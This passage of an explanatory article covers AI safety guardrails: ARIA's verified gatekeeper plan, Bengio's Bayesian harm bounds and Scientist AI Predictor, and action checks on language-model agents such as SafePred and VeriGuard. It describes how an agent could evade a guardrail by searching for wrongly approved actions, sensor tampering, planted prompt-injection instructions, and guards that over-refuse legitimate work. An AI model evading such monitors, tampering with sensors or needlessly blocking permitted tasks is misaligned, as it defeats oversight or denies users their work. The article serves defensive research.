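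The world model is a collection of driving scenarios. It contains models of the car's own components, other road users, the road, the weather and the time of day. Engineers write some of these models and derive others from data. Because the car will eventually meet something outside them, the design also includes a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Monitors check for signs that the main model's assumptions are about to fail. If fog starts to form around a car verified for clear weather, the backup should take over while the cameras can still detect the road, because simply switching off a moving car is unsafe.

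Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale from 0 to 10 for the verifier. Its low levels include ordinary testing, which is improvised at Level 1 and standardised at Level 2. They suggest that if a car drives a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of passing. The result may also stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them.

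At Level 3, a program fills in a template at random, varying the pedestrian's speed or the angle of the sun. At Levels 4 and 5, it searches for ways to make the car crash, changing the scene in response to what the car does and, at Level 5, to what happens inside the car's software. The methods at Levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible situation if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a calculation of how much remains uncovered when the program stops.

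A Level 9 verifier produces an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to be correct relative to the world model. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the limit is zero. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and think Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow.

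### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to build such a system. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described the plan for the programme, which now has £59 million in funding. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a much larger undertaking than the safety filter of the same name.

Teams of experts would write a mathematical model of a task, such as running an electricity grid, and a safety specification for it. AI systems of roughly human ability would draft the parts of the model and specification from scientific papers and data, and people would review every change, as programmers review code. A second group of AI systems would search for proofs, which a small, trusted program would check. Meanwhile, a training process would turn a powerful AI model into a controller simple enough to verify. The controller would be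 used only with a proof that its chance of doing something unsafe stayed below a set limit under every starting condition the mathematical model allowed.

Dalrymple's sample specification compares what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

```
Probability that there is some person v who
    is harmed if the AI acts, and
    is not harmed if the AI does nothing        <  1 in 10,000
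```

In the hole example, a robot that stands still while the person falls in meets the specification, because she would have fallen anyway. A robot that bumps into her to stop the fall also meets it, because she would have been harmed anyway. The specification therefore permits a rescue but doesn't require one. Because it treats harm as yes or no, it would also let the robot injure her far worse than the fall would have.

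Verifying a whole neural network in advance might be too hard, so Dalrymple included a fallback that works like a predictive safety filter. A fast verifier checks each proposed action, and a simple backup controller takes over if the verifier cannot confirm in time that the system would very probably be able to return to safety afterwards.

The larger political aim was an agreement among companies and governments to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, which might be possible after one convincing demonstration. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theory model, such an agreement could hold if the whole effort took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

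### What became of the plan

ARIA had intended to fund one institution to do the machine-learning work, but cancelled the plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Many of the abilities he had planned to pay for now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth selecting. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof.

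ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as power grids because it concluded that progress in AI had disproved the call's main assumption. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the call assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, in which case a safeguarded way of using it would have been a real alternative. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

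In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, through open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The method did not spread because the proofs took so much labour, which AI could reduce.

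By November 2026, ARIA was giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Smaller projects on physical systems will continue until their scheduled end. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

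ARIA's stated reasons did not include a technical failure of the gatekeeper design. But the cancelled call was the programme's main chance to test the design on a physical system, and whether it would work on one is still as uncertain as it was in 2024.

### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Sceptics point out that engineers have used formal verification for decades, yet no car or drone comes with a proof that it will not hurt anyone. NASA's engineers applied such methods to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain programming errors, but not a faulty transistor or a boulder at the landing spot.

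The dispute is sharpest over DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a conservative bound. A critic may answer that knowing what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a related proposal required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

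Defenders reply that the machine need not understand biology. A safety board could list approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is a good answer for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues also propose. It does not help with the AI that judges unfamiliar sequences, and the board would still have to rely on ordinary evidence to decide which sequences are safe.

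Their more general reply is that a world model only has to be sound, meaning that it can leave many possibilities open as long as what actually happens is among them. The sceptics doubt that a verifier using such a model could approve anything useful. The example with the brakes shows that it can for a robot in a corridor. For a chatbot, a sound model would have to allow for everything a reader might do after reading a reply, so a verifier might have to refuse nearly every reply. Nobody has yet shown how to narrow the possibilities without guessing. ARIA avoided the problem in its criteria for early applications, where it asked for systems that science already understands and whose behaviour is predictable in principle.

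Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for planning may not be accurate enough for verification, because a planner needs to find only one course of action that works, while a verifier has to rule out every course that ends badly. The planner's model may also be a mass of numbers that no one can audit.

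Hatfield-Dodds objects instead that the approach moves the problem without solving it. People must now ask whether the world model matches the world and whether the verification is sound, rather than whether the AI is safe. He would rather they list the specific dangers and ask directly why each would or wouldn't occur. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down where regulators and outsiders can challenge them. That is an advantage, but the result still depends on those assumptions being true, which is less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Their reply also leaves out an advantage of road tests, which expose a car to hazards that nobody thought to model.

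Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This counts against the part of ARIA's plan that needed a verified neural network. It applies less to designs that check each output, because the verifier never has to analyze the AI itself. Both he and the defenders want formal verification used alongside other methods, so they disagree mainly about how much it can guarantee.

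Both sides have reason to worry about whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them. A certificate for a DNA synthesiser is useless if somebody has altered its circuit board. Ammann lists among the programme's unsolved problems how to give people who did not carry out the verification good grounds to believe that it applies to this particular system.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the results. This removes much of an old objection to formal proofs, that they require too much expert labour. The AI that finds a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any faulty step.

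The gain already extends to working software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from ARIA, describes how the organisation behind Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. The organisation then proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original data exactly.

Controllers that contain neural networks are harder. Ammann writes that a direct proof that such a controller keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. An AI might instead find a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to discover but easy to check. The braking robot has a simple one. Let *d* be its distance from the hole, *v* its speed and *a* the braking rate, and consider

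*d* − *v*²/2*a*.

While the robot brakes, both terms shrink at the rate *v*, so their difference stays the same. If the difference is positive when braking starts, it is still positive when the robot stops, so the robot has stopped short of the edge. This algebra takes one line and applies to every starting distance and speed.

The theorem about zlib concerns only the program, and everything it depends on could be stated. The robot's certificate depends on *a*, which is a fact about brakes. If the brakes are worn, as in the earlier example, the robot can still fall in even though every step of the proof is correct. A better theorem prover would not have prevented this, because the error is in a premise.

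*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system was built correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. Proofs that take little effort to produce help with verification. AI can also help with validation by gathering measurements, drafting equations or looking for cases where two candidate models disagree, but somebody then has to compare the outcome with the world.

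As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects human effort to shift to auditing the specifications and assumptions, because trust will depend on them. For subjects such as epidemics and ecosystems, whose causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a weaker standard, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still have the wrong infection rate.

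## Estimating the probability of harm across many possible worlds

The certificate for the braking robot relies on a single figure for the brakes, and the robot can fall into the hole if that figure is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check, called a guardrail, that keeps many world models at once, called theories. The guardrail gives each theory a probability and updates it as observations arrive. When the task controller proposes an action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

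The probabilities follow Bayes' rule. A theory *τ* starts with a prior probability *P*(*τ*). After the system has seen data *D*, the theory's new probability, called its posterior, is proportional to

*P*(*τ*) × *P*(*D* | *τ*),

where *P*(*D* | *τ*) is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory gives its own probability for it. Developers therefore don't have to write a formal safety rule, but they do need data that carry information about harm.

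### Three theories about one pedestrian

Suppose again that the person has stopped beside the hole and the task controller proposes to drive past her. The robot has three theories about her:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of a collision if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Settled: she will stay where she is | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Restless: she shifts about now and then | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Leaving: she is about to walk back across the robot's path | 0.05 | 0.6 |

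The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.033. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average lets the robot proceed. A guardrail that uses the theory with the highest risk stops it, because 0.6 is above the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues explain the cautious rule by imagining a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote may overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

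Averaging is still reasonable. If the robot meets many people like this one and its probabilities are accurate, about 3.3 per cent of its passes will end in a collision, which is within the limit. The cautious rule is instead meant to limit the risk to this particular person, whichever theory is true of her, and if she is leaving, her risk is twelve times the limit.

A guardrail that considered every conceivable theory would refuse nearly everything, because somebody can always invent a theory in which driving past is fatal. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable, with posteriors *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and keep the *n*th theory only if

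*p_n* ≥ *α*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p_n*).

The designer chooses *α*, a number between 0 and 1. The settled theory always passes this test. The restless theory passes if 0.25 is at least *α* × 0.95, and the leaving theory passes if 0.05 is at least *α* × 1.

| *α* | Theories kept | Highest risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three | 60% | Refuse |
| Above 0.05, up to about 0.26 | Settled and restless | 1% | Allow |
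| Above about 0.26 | Settled | 0.1% | Allow |

A tiny change in *α* around 0.05 thus moves the estimated risk from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

The refusal may be temporary. Suppose the robot waits for as long as the pass would have taken, and she stays out of its path. The chance of her doing so was only 40 per cent under the leaving theory but at least 99 per cent under the other two, so the leaving theory's probability falls from 5 to 2.1 per cent. It falls to 0.84 per cent after a second such interval and 0.34 per cent after a third. With *α* = 0.01 the robot may go after the second interval, and with *α* = 0.001 after the fifth.

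Waiting helps only if the theories disagree about what the robot will see while it waits. A false theory might match the true one except that it predicts disaster when the robot drives past. If the robot therefore refuses to drive past, it never collects the evidence against that theory. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

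### The two bounds

Let *h*(*τ*) be the probability of harm from the proposed action according to theory *τ*, and let *τ*\* be the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging distribution. Films of unrelated pedestrians, picked at random, would come close. For such data, the guardrail finds the theory *τ*′ with the largest value of *P*(*τ* | *D*) × *h*(*τ*). After enough observations,

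*h*(*τ*\*) ≤ *h*(*τ*′).

The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most probable one with enough data. *τ*′ is then no more probable than the true theory. Since the product for *τ*′ is at least as large as the product for the true theory, the harm estimate from *τ*′ must be at least as high as the true theory's.

In the example, the products are 0.0007 for the settled theory, 0.0025 for the restless theory and 0.03 for the leaving theory, so this rule also picks the leaving theory and rejects the action.

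The bound needs several assumptions:

- The true theory is among those considered, with a prior above zero.
- The theories can be numbered one by one, and no two of them make identical predictions.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The system calculates the posteriors exactly.

The theorem doesn't tell the designer how many observations are enough.

A robot's own log breaks the independence assumption, because what the robot sees depends on where it has driven. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use the set of plausible theories defined by *α*. The designer chooses *δ*, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

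*α* < *δ* × *P*(*τ*\*),

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. This applies to every action the guardrail considers, from the first observation onwards. The theories no longer have to be distinct, but the true one must still be on the list.

This is because the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far. A run of misleading observations can lower it, but the chance that it ever falls below *δ* times the theory's prior is at most *δ*. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. The price does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. If *α* is low enough, the guardrail will therefore probably never discard the true theory.

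When there are many theories, this guarantee requires a very small *α*, so the guardrail has to keep theories that the evidence has almost ruled out. If the robot's three theories started out equally probable and the designer wants 99 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.0033. With a million equally probable theories, it must be below one in 100 million.

Keeping theories that the data cannot distinguish also has the benefit of helping to prevent sensor tampering. Suppose a robot learns about harm from a bump sensor. One theory is that harm occurs when the robot hits somebody, and another is that it occurs when the sensor records a hit. Both theories predict the same data while the sensor works, but their predictions can differ for an action that would disconnect it. With a low enough *α*, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. It can then refuse to disconnect the sensor, provided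 that tampering is a harm under the theory about real hits. It has to refuse the first attempt, because the records will favour the wrong theory once the sensor is disconnected.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a random set of up to ten features, which the player can see. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and random noise makes each payout vary. The game lasts up to 25 pulls, but if a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends.

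The player favours levers that it expects to pay well, which are also the ones most likely to explode. Bengio and colleagues designed the game this way to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists counts as one theory, and all start out equally probable. These are the results over 10,000 games:

| Guardrail | Where the risk estimate comes from | Result |
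|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory, which the guardrail is given | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Average | All theories, weighted by probability | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Independent-data rule | The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, like the plausible set with a low *α* |
| Plausible set, *α* near 0 | The most alarming of many theories | Rejected almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
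| Plausible set, *α* near 1 | The most alarming of very few theories | Rarely rejected anything, so frequent deaths |

Raising *α* increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10 per cent, early explosions eventually reduced it. At middling values of *α*, the plausible set performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

A 10 per cent threshold was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because a player that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Shields with fixed limits have the same problem.

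The experiment also shows why a guardrail can look more cautious than it is. At high values of *α*, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires. But these overestimates came mostly from safer levers, where they matter less. When a lever had a 50 per cent chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

These results give no practical reason to prefer the plausible set to a simple average. The plausible set's advantage is its guarantee, but 99 per cent confidence in this game would require an *α* below about 0.00001, and the guardrail would then reject almost everything. Conditions in the game were also favourable to all the guardrails, because the true theory was always on the list and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

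### When the true theory is not on the list

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when a system's theories don't include the true one. The system watches a fair coin but has only two theories, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same amount. However long it watches, it keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. A robot's beliefs could swing in the same way if it watched a pedestrian who was equally likely to step left or right, but its only theories were "usually left" and "usually right".

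A weaker result still holds when the data are independent. The probability then concentrates on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary walking very well and still be wrong about the rare step that gets someone run over.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the assumption circular, because confirming that some theory on the list is accurate enough about harm requires the same check of the world model that the guarantee seemed to replace. The note is a weak source, since it is unsigned and the forum LessWrong rejected it under its ban on AI-written text, but the objection follows from the assumption that Bengio and colleagues state themselves.

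A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a partial answer by allowing a theory to be any causal model that somebody could write in words, mathematics or computer code, at any length. The candidate theories would then include every known scientific model, and shorter theories would get higher priors.

This makes the assumption much more believable, but it weakens the 2024 bound. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. To be sure of keeping that theory from the start, *α* would have to be even smaller, and the guardrail would have to include an enormous number of absurd theories. To avoid this, the 2024 paper suggests working with partial theories, such as short stories about what could go wrong, so that no single theory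 has to describe everything correctly.

### Scientist AI

A computer can calculate exact posteriors for 1,024 theories about a slot machine, but not for every theory about the world. Bengio plans to train a neural network to approximate the posteriors. His *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that such estimates should improve with more computing power, whereas most AI dangers get worse as systems become more powerful.

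The network is the core of Scientist AI, the main project of LawZero. Bengio launched this non-profit in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero calls the network the Predictor. It takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Most language models learn to predict what a person would write. If many people write that a ramp is safe, such a model may repeat the claim. LawZero wants to label nearly all training text as something that somebody said, and to reserve a different format for facts such as measurements and proved theorems. When the Predictor learns from "the foreman wrote that the ramp is safe", it must also estimate whether the ramp is safe. The foreman's wish to finish on time may explain the sentence better than the ramp being safe does. Bengio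 gave a similar example in an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if many people claim that the Earth is flat, the Predictor can still give that a low probability, because shared false beliefs explain the claims better than a flat Earth does.

The other main design choice is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Otherwise, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Even with this choice, it may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

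To use the Predictor as a guardrail, the surrounding code queries it for the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and the probability if it withholds the answer. The code converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. For a robot, withholding could mean standing still. If standing still beside the person carries a 0.1 per cent risk of harm and driving past carries a 3.3 per cent risk, driving past raises the log-odds by about 3.5.

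This guardrail differs from the 2024 one because its Predictor approximates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. In the pedestrian example, its target would be 3.3 per cent, not the 60 per cent predicted under the leaving theory. Any extra caution has to come from the threshold or from a separate estimate of how reliable the Predictor's output is.

The comparison also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other situations need a different default. The person walking towards the hole is one such case.

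### What the safety case establishes about honesty

In the 2026 paper, a Predictor is honest if its answers depend on its prior, its data and the theories available to it, and not on what it would gain from an answer. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that swapping the labels on possible futures, in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, swaps the exact posterior's answers too, so the posterior cannot favour one such future over another. They also prove that if training brings the Predictor close enough to the posterior, it will very rarely be confident where the posterior is not. They assume that training brings it that close.

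A real network will never match the posterior exactly, so they also ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem states that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far their answers are, overall, from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

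The proof takes only a few lines, and the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of networks make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

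The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and in practice they may be far from it. A network that wrongly rates one kind of flattery as harmless could approve all 10,000 replies through that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises. They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

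The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what actually happens. If the training data contain nothing about wet floors, an honest Predictor may approve a drive that ends in the hole. The network may also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. The paper only partly addresses this problem, by having the Predictor explain its answers with statements whose probabilities it must also estimate.

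The safety case contains no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and points to proposed experiments that would test those assumptions. In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models while the models processed a particular sentence, and the models could often identify the sentence. This may matter for whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it does not test how well a network estimates harm.

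### Putting the Predictor inside an agent

The first planned use is to check the actions of AI agents that nobody fully trusts. Bengio and colleagues point out that the combined system can be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They want the code around the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, but their safety case does not cover the resulting agent.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described a further step, in which a developer could ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and then choose the action with the highest probability. Wiblin replied that critics once objected that a supposedly harmless question-answering system could easily be turned into an agent this way. Bengio agreed, and said he wants to do it in a way that preserves the safety guarantees.

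He is concerned about an agent much cleverer than its guardrail. Neural networks always make some mistakes, and the agent could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as users find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent tries 1,000 variants of a harmful action and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent.

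As remedies, Bengio proposes training the agent with a modified version of the Predictor's own method and having the Predictor rate the reliability of each estimate. The guardrail could then refuse any action whose risk the Predictor cannot estimate reliably. In July 2026, LawZero described these agents as current research. The reliability ratings will stop many bad proposals, but only if the Predictor correctly identifies its unreliable estimates. An agent searching for weaknesses would get past this check by finding actions for which the Predictor rates a wrong estimate as reliable.

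## Predictive checks on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software that turns its output into clicks, shell commands or emails and feeds back the results. Several research groups have added a check on proposed actions before the computer carries them out. These checks have greatly reduced rule violations on benchmarks, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from prediction.

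Three systems show the range of designs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to predict what an action would lead to. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, calculates the probability of trouble from records of the agent's earlier behaviour. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the code that approves or refuses actions follows its rule, but does not predict outcomes.

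| | SafePred | ProbGuard | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A text description of the screen, plus the task, the plan and up to seven recent steps | A few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on | Values that a language model extracts from the agent's text |
| World model | A language model | A Markov chain: a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next | None |
| Safety specification | Policies that a language model extracts from safety documents | A formula such as "never enter an unsafe state" | Conditions that a language model drafts from a user's request |
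| Verifier | The same language model, which lists the policies an action would break | A model checker, which computes the chance of staying safe | A program verifier in advance, then the verified code for each action |
| Backup policy | Revise the plan and propose something else | Stop, or warn the agent | End the task, block the action, halt the tool or request a new plan |

### Deleting a folder

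Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder called "old results". A check like SafePred's would go as follows:

1. The guard collects the file listing on the screen, the user's request, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the proposed command.
2. It predicts the immediate change: the folder disappears and 40 gigabytes become free.
3. It predicts the longer-term effect: a monthly report reads its figures from this folder, so the next report will fail, and there is no other copy.
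4. It compares both predictions with its policies. One forbids destroying data that the user has not agreed to lose, so the risk score rises above the threshold.
5. It blocks the command and returns an explanation with an alternative, such as compressing the folder. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new command, which the guard checks in the same way.

Step 3 is the hard one because there might be no mention of the monthly report on the screen. Chen and colleagues ask for a general statement about later effects instead of a step-by-step simulation because they consider long simulations unreliable on a computer whose contents can change at any moment.

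The algorithm limits the number of attempts, but step 5 doesn't specify a safe action, like braking to a stop, for when they run out. Stopping the task is usually harmless, but in one of the paper's examples, a planted message on the screen told an agent to abandon the code it was indenting, and the guard correctly treated stopping as the violation.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 87 to 99 per cent. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions, it rose from 55 to 98 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks. Average latency roughly tripled, and the guard wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe steps. If these errors are independent, a task with 20 safe steps has a 60 per cent chance of at least one needless interruption.

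There is much less evidence on delayed harm. In the paper's 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent followed the policies in 41. With either SafePred or a simple safety prompt, it also followed them in the other three, but with the prompt it completed only one of the 44 tasks.

A smaller world model can remove most of the delay. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a small neural network that keeps a running numerical summary of what the agent has done. Each check takes 25 milliseconds, and the system stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96 per cent of unsafe long runs. But nobody can read its prediction about the folder, because it is a list of numbers rather than a sentence about a monthly report.

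### Predicting from the agent's habits

ProbGuard would reduce the folder to a few facts, such as whether a backup exists. Suppose that in earlier runs without a backup, the agent deleted the folder 30 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of those deletions destroyed something the user needed. The chance of staying safe is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, ProbGuard intervenes before the agent proposes a deletion.

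A small set of runs may contain no accidents, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible. If the agent deleted the folder 30 times without losing anything, and the only possible results are "loss" and "no loss", the chain still gives loss a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

ProbGuard bases its forecast on what the agent usually does, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier assume that the system will act as safely as possible after its next step. ProbGuard's approach is more realistic, but its forecast may be wrong once a developer updates the agent.

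Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. Without ProbGuard, 41 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59 per cent of its tasks. With an alarm threshold of 90 per cent, stopping the robot at each alarm reduced unsafe runs to 3 per cent, but also reduced completed tasks to 10 per cent. When a warning was added to the robot's prompt instead, 14 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 48 per cent of its tasks.

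The tests for false alarms used only a driving simulator, with driving software that does not use a language model. The monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30 per cent, but it raised them in three-quarters of safe cases at 50 per cent and in every safe case at 70 per cent. At the lowest threshold it still warned before every violation, though in one scenario only a hundredth of a second before.

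The household check took less than 50 milliseconds because the monitor stored its calculations in advance. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs, but even their weaker statistical guarantee would need at least 185. They also warn that the guarantee does not cover a badly chosen set of facts. If the set omits "the monthly report uses this folder", for example, more runs will not reveal that fact.

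### A proof about the rule

For the folder, VeriGuard might turn a user's request into this rule:

```
Allow a deletion only if
    the folder is inside the project, and
    a backup exists
```

A language model writes code for the rule, and a program verifier proves that the code never allows a deletion unless both conditions hold. When the agent proposes a deletion, another language-model call reads the agent's text and fills in the facts that the code checks. If the agent wrote that it had made a backup when it had not, the code may approve the deletion, and the user would lose the folder. The proof would still be correct, as it was for the robot with worn brakes.

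Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against several kinds of attack, including instructions planted in an agent's input or memory. For an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut the attack success rate from 52 per cent to zero and raised the task completion rate from 42 to 63 per cent. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, but it interfered more with legitimate work, and the agent completed only 40 per cent of its tasks.

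The attack rate had already reached zero before the researchers added the proof step, so the test cannot show what the proof contributed. On a separate benchmark of web tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99 per cent of forbidden actions, but about 9 per cent of its refusals were mistakes. The researchers call the run-time check lightweight but do not separately report how long its required language-model call takes.

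They also compared three backup policies. Ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent never finished a task under attack. Asking the agent for a new plan preserved most of the useful work but let 12 per cent of attacks succeed, because the agent could ignore the request. Asking for a new plan and halting the suspicious tool stopped every attack and gave the highest completion rate.

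### Is the prediction responsible for the gain?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guards like SafePred with four newer models. On office-style digital tasks, a guard that could block actions raised every model's safety score by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as many tokens as an unguarded agent. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

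They then changed the feedback that the guard gave to one of the agents, built on Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback on the digital tasks | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant text produced a higher safety score than real predictions, so part of the gain seems to come from interrupting the agent rather than from telling it what would happen. The inverted predictions show that a safety score can be misleading on its own, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule.

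More surprisingly, the agent in the last row did no better when it saw the actual result of each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, than when it used predictions. Each step can pass a check even if the whole sequence is unsafe, just as a robot can leave its safe set before it hits anything. Longer forecasts would help if they were accurate, but in a separate test of seven models, Zhao and colleagues found that several missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

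### Copying the world, and what the copy leaves out

A sandbox lets an agent's designers test a harmful action by running it on a copy. Robot engineers can't test injuries to pedestrians this way, because they can't undo the harm of pushing someone into a hole. A computer can delete a copy of a folder and report exactly which files disappeared, while the original stays intact.

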